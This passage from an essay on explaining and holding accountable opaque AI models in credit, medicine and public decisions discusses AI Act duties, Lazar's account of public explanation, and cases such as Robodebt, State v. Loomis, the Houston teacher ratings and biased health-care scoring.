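Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that such tools cannot rule out bias, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. If past discrimination left women with shorter credit histories, a model that isn't given an applicant's sex could still refuse women more often. Kim therefore wants regulators to keep auditing results. This seems right, and the two approaches complement each other, because an audit of last year's decisions is more useful if the lender can prove which model made them.

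Kroll (2018) argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. If this means that somebody can explain each answer a large neural network gives, the evidence from interpretability research is against it. But Kroll's argument also concerns purpose and design. Whoever puts a system into use has judged it fit for some task, and an overseer can ask how they reached that judgment.

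US bank regulators took much the same view in 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people independent of the developers and with enough influence to get a model changed. Reviewers were to examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its predictions with outcomes and keep monitoring it. If a vendor kept a model's details secret, the bank was to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority also calls for independent validation in principles that took effect in May 2024.

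A reviewer could do most of this with Dana's ensemble. Judging its design would be hardest, because that includes asking whether the relationships inside the model make sense. With a GAM, the reviewer could object to a particular curve.

The AI Act will place comparable duties on developers of high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. Their instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it, but must describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, but neither article bans black boxes.

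These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. A private lender that starts using a model before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if it later changes the model's design significantly. The exemption seems to cover the whole Act except its prohibitions, so Dana might also have no Article 86 right against such a lender. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

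Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticizes the law for focusing on developers and neglecting other causes of this bias, such as people's work setting. The apartment experiments support this criticism. Asking people for their own estimate first made them use the model more safely, and the organization using a system often decides the order of such steps.

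### Reasons owed to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues that good results are not enough when some people govern others, and that those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the right to make the decision. Citizens can hold them to this only if they can find out how decisions came about.

In one of Lazar's examples, a town appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. When one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident cannot tell whether the order comes from a real constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority.

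Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and less to each person affected. The public or its representatives need to know what rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse a decision, and who authorized it. He does not think a technical account of the model is essential.

Lazar discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme, which shows how much such an explanation can reveal. The government used an automated system that averaged people's income over time and demanded that they repay welfare benefits. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 of income each time she claimed. Any clerk could follow this calculation, but Lazar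 objects that the government had no right to apply it.

Lazar objects that London's argument for putting accuracy ahead of explanation would also justify obeying a wise dictator. He adds that medicine has three features that other uses of models often lack: trials can show whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. If a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts another arrest, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

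Another objection is that people cannot fully explain their own decisions either. Lazar replies that institutions can show what procedure an official followed, what evidence was available and what rationale the official gave, without having to read the official's mind. An organization that uses a model can keep similar records.

This reply works less well for another of Lazar's requirements, that explanations show a system decided for the right reasons, because records of procedure cannot show that. The evidence has to come from the model, and common explanation methods often describe complex models incorrectly. Lazar's position therefore seems to require more technical understanding than he allows, at least for courts and welfare agencies. He partly meets this need by recommending, where possible, models in which each input's contribution can be identified.

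The argument applies less clearly to Dana's lender, because she can apply for a loan elsewhere. It would apply more strongly if most lenders bought the same model, since one company's design choices would then largely determine who could borrow.

### Rudin's rule and the burden of proof

Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists would go further than any of these laws, which regulate what a lender must explain or test but let the lender choose the model.

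The effect of her rule would depend on who has the burden of proof. When outcomes are noisy and the test is small, a gap of two or three points in error rates could easily be luck, so no one can show whether the lender's black box is better or the two models are equally good. The lender must then use the simple model if it has to prove an advantage, but may keep the black box if the regulator has to prove equality.

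Placing the burden of proof on the lender would give it a reason to run larger tests, and it has the data to do so. The same rule could harm hospital patients, who might receive worse diagnoses while the hospital gathered the evidence. A legislature could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how much accuracy it will give up for each kind of decision.

The rule would probably require an interpretable model for the FICO records, where an EBM did almost as well as the best model. It would rarely require one for images or text. It may also require one for fewer tabular datasets over time, because the newest foundation models have increased their lead over interpretable models.

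### Secrecy, complexity and the wrong target

A rule about interpretable models would not fix every failure that people blame on black boxes. In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the facts that went into the scores and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also told courts not to let a score determine a sentence, and required each report containing the scores to carry warnings, including one about the secrecy.

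Loomis's problem was secrecy and perhaps not complexity, since Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if the company published it. He could check his own answers, but not how much his age had counted or whether the company had added up the points correctly.

Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test scores, and used the ratings in decisions about dismissal. The software company SAS kept the code secret, so no teacher could recalculate a score. In 2017, a federal judge let teachers take a due-process claim against the district to trial. He noted that correcting an error in one teacher's data would mean rerunning the model for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify.

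The judge did not think that SAS had to reveal its secrets. The district could use a secret model, but it could not dismiss teachers because of that model's scores. The model was also complicated, so most teachers would have needed an expert to use the code. But the expert would only have had to recalculate a score, which is possible without understanding every part of the model.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The study compared the program's scores with the records of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra care, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The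 fault arose because it scored patients by predicted cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

Suppose care costs $2,000 a year per chronic illness for white patients and $1,500 for Black patients, and the hospital enrolls anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four illnesses, but a Black patient needs six, because five come to only $7,500. A scorecard or a GAM that predicted these costs perfectly would also require Black patients to be sicker to qualify.

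A readable model might have made the problem easier to notice, for instance if past spending earned most of the points. But anyone who knew that the program predicted cost could have asked whether cost was a good measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing patients' scores with their illnesses, without tracing how the program calculated the scores. They then trained their own models on different targets. Among the patients the models ranked neediest, 14 percent were Black when the target was total cost and 27 percent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

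### Who pays for the harm

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why nobody may answer for harm done by software. So many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, users blame the computer, and owners disclaim liability. These problems can arise even when programmers understand the code well.

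A law can make someone pay without requiring anyone to explain the model. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. An injured person normally has to prove the defect and its link to the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the person need only show that the defect, the link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but this may be hard if it does not understand its own model.

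The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it could help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic model. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so Dana would have to rely on other laws, such as those on credit and equal treatment.

Incomplete understanding of a model matters more where the injured person must prove carelessness. A hospital could argue that nobody could have foreseen its model's particular mistake. This defence is weak if a routine test would have revealed the mistake, or if the hospital knew that such models can fail on unusual patients and made no plan for that. In the second case, the hospital could foresee the kind of failure, even if it could not foresee the particular mistake.

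### What incomplete understanding excuses

A lender that cannot interpret its model cannot honestly promise that an applicant's sex never affects the result through other facts, or that the model has no faults outside the conditions the lender has tested. The lender may also be unable to say which combination of facts led to a refusal.

If a decision requires one of these assurances, the lender should have to provide it even if it doesn't understand the model, because it chose the model. The EU court took this position when it refused to accept complexity as an excuse. The lender would have to use a model it can understand, restrict the black box to cases where the assurance is unnecessary, or have a person decide for reasons they can state. A hospital may have a better excuse if the only model it can understand would misdiagnose more patients, but it would still have to show that the difference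 in accuracy is real.

The lender can give Dana most of what she needs without anyone understanding the 500 trees. It can keep the exact version of the model that scored her and let her correct the facts the model used. It can tell her a change that would have reversed the decision, after running the model with that change to make sure. It can also give her case to an employee with the time and authority to overrule the model.
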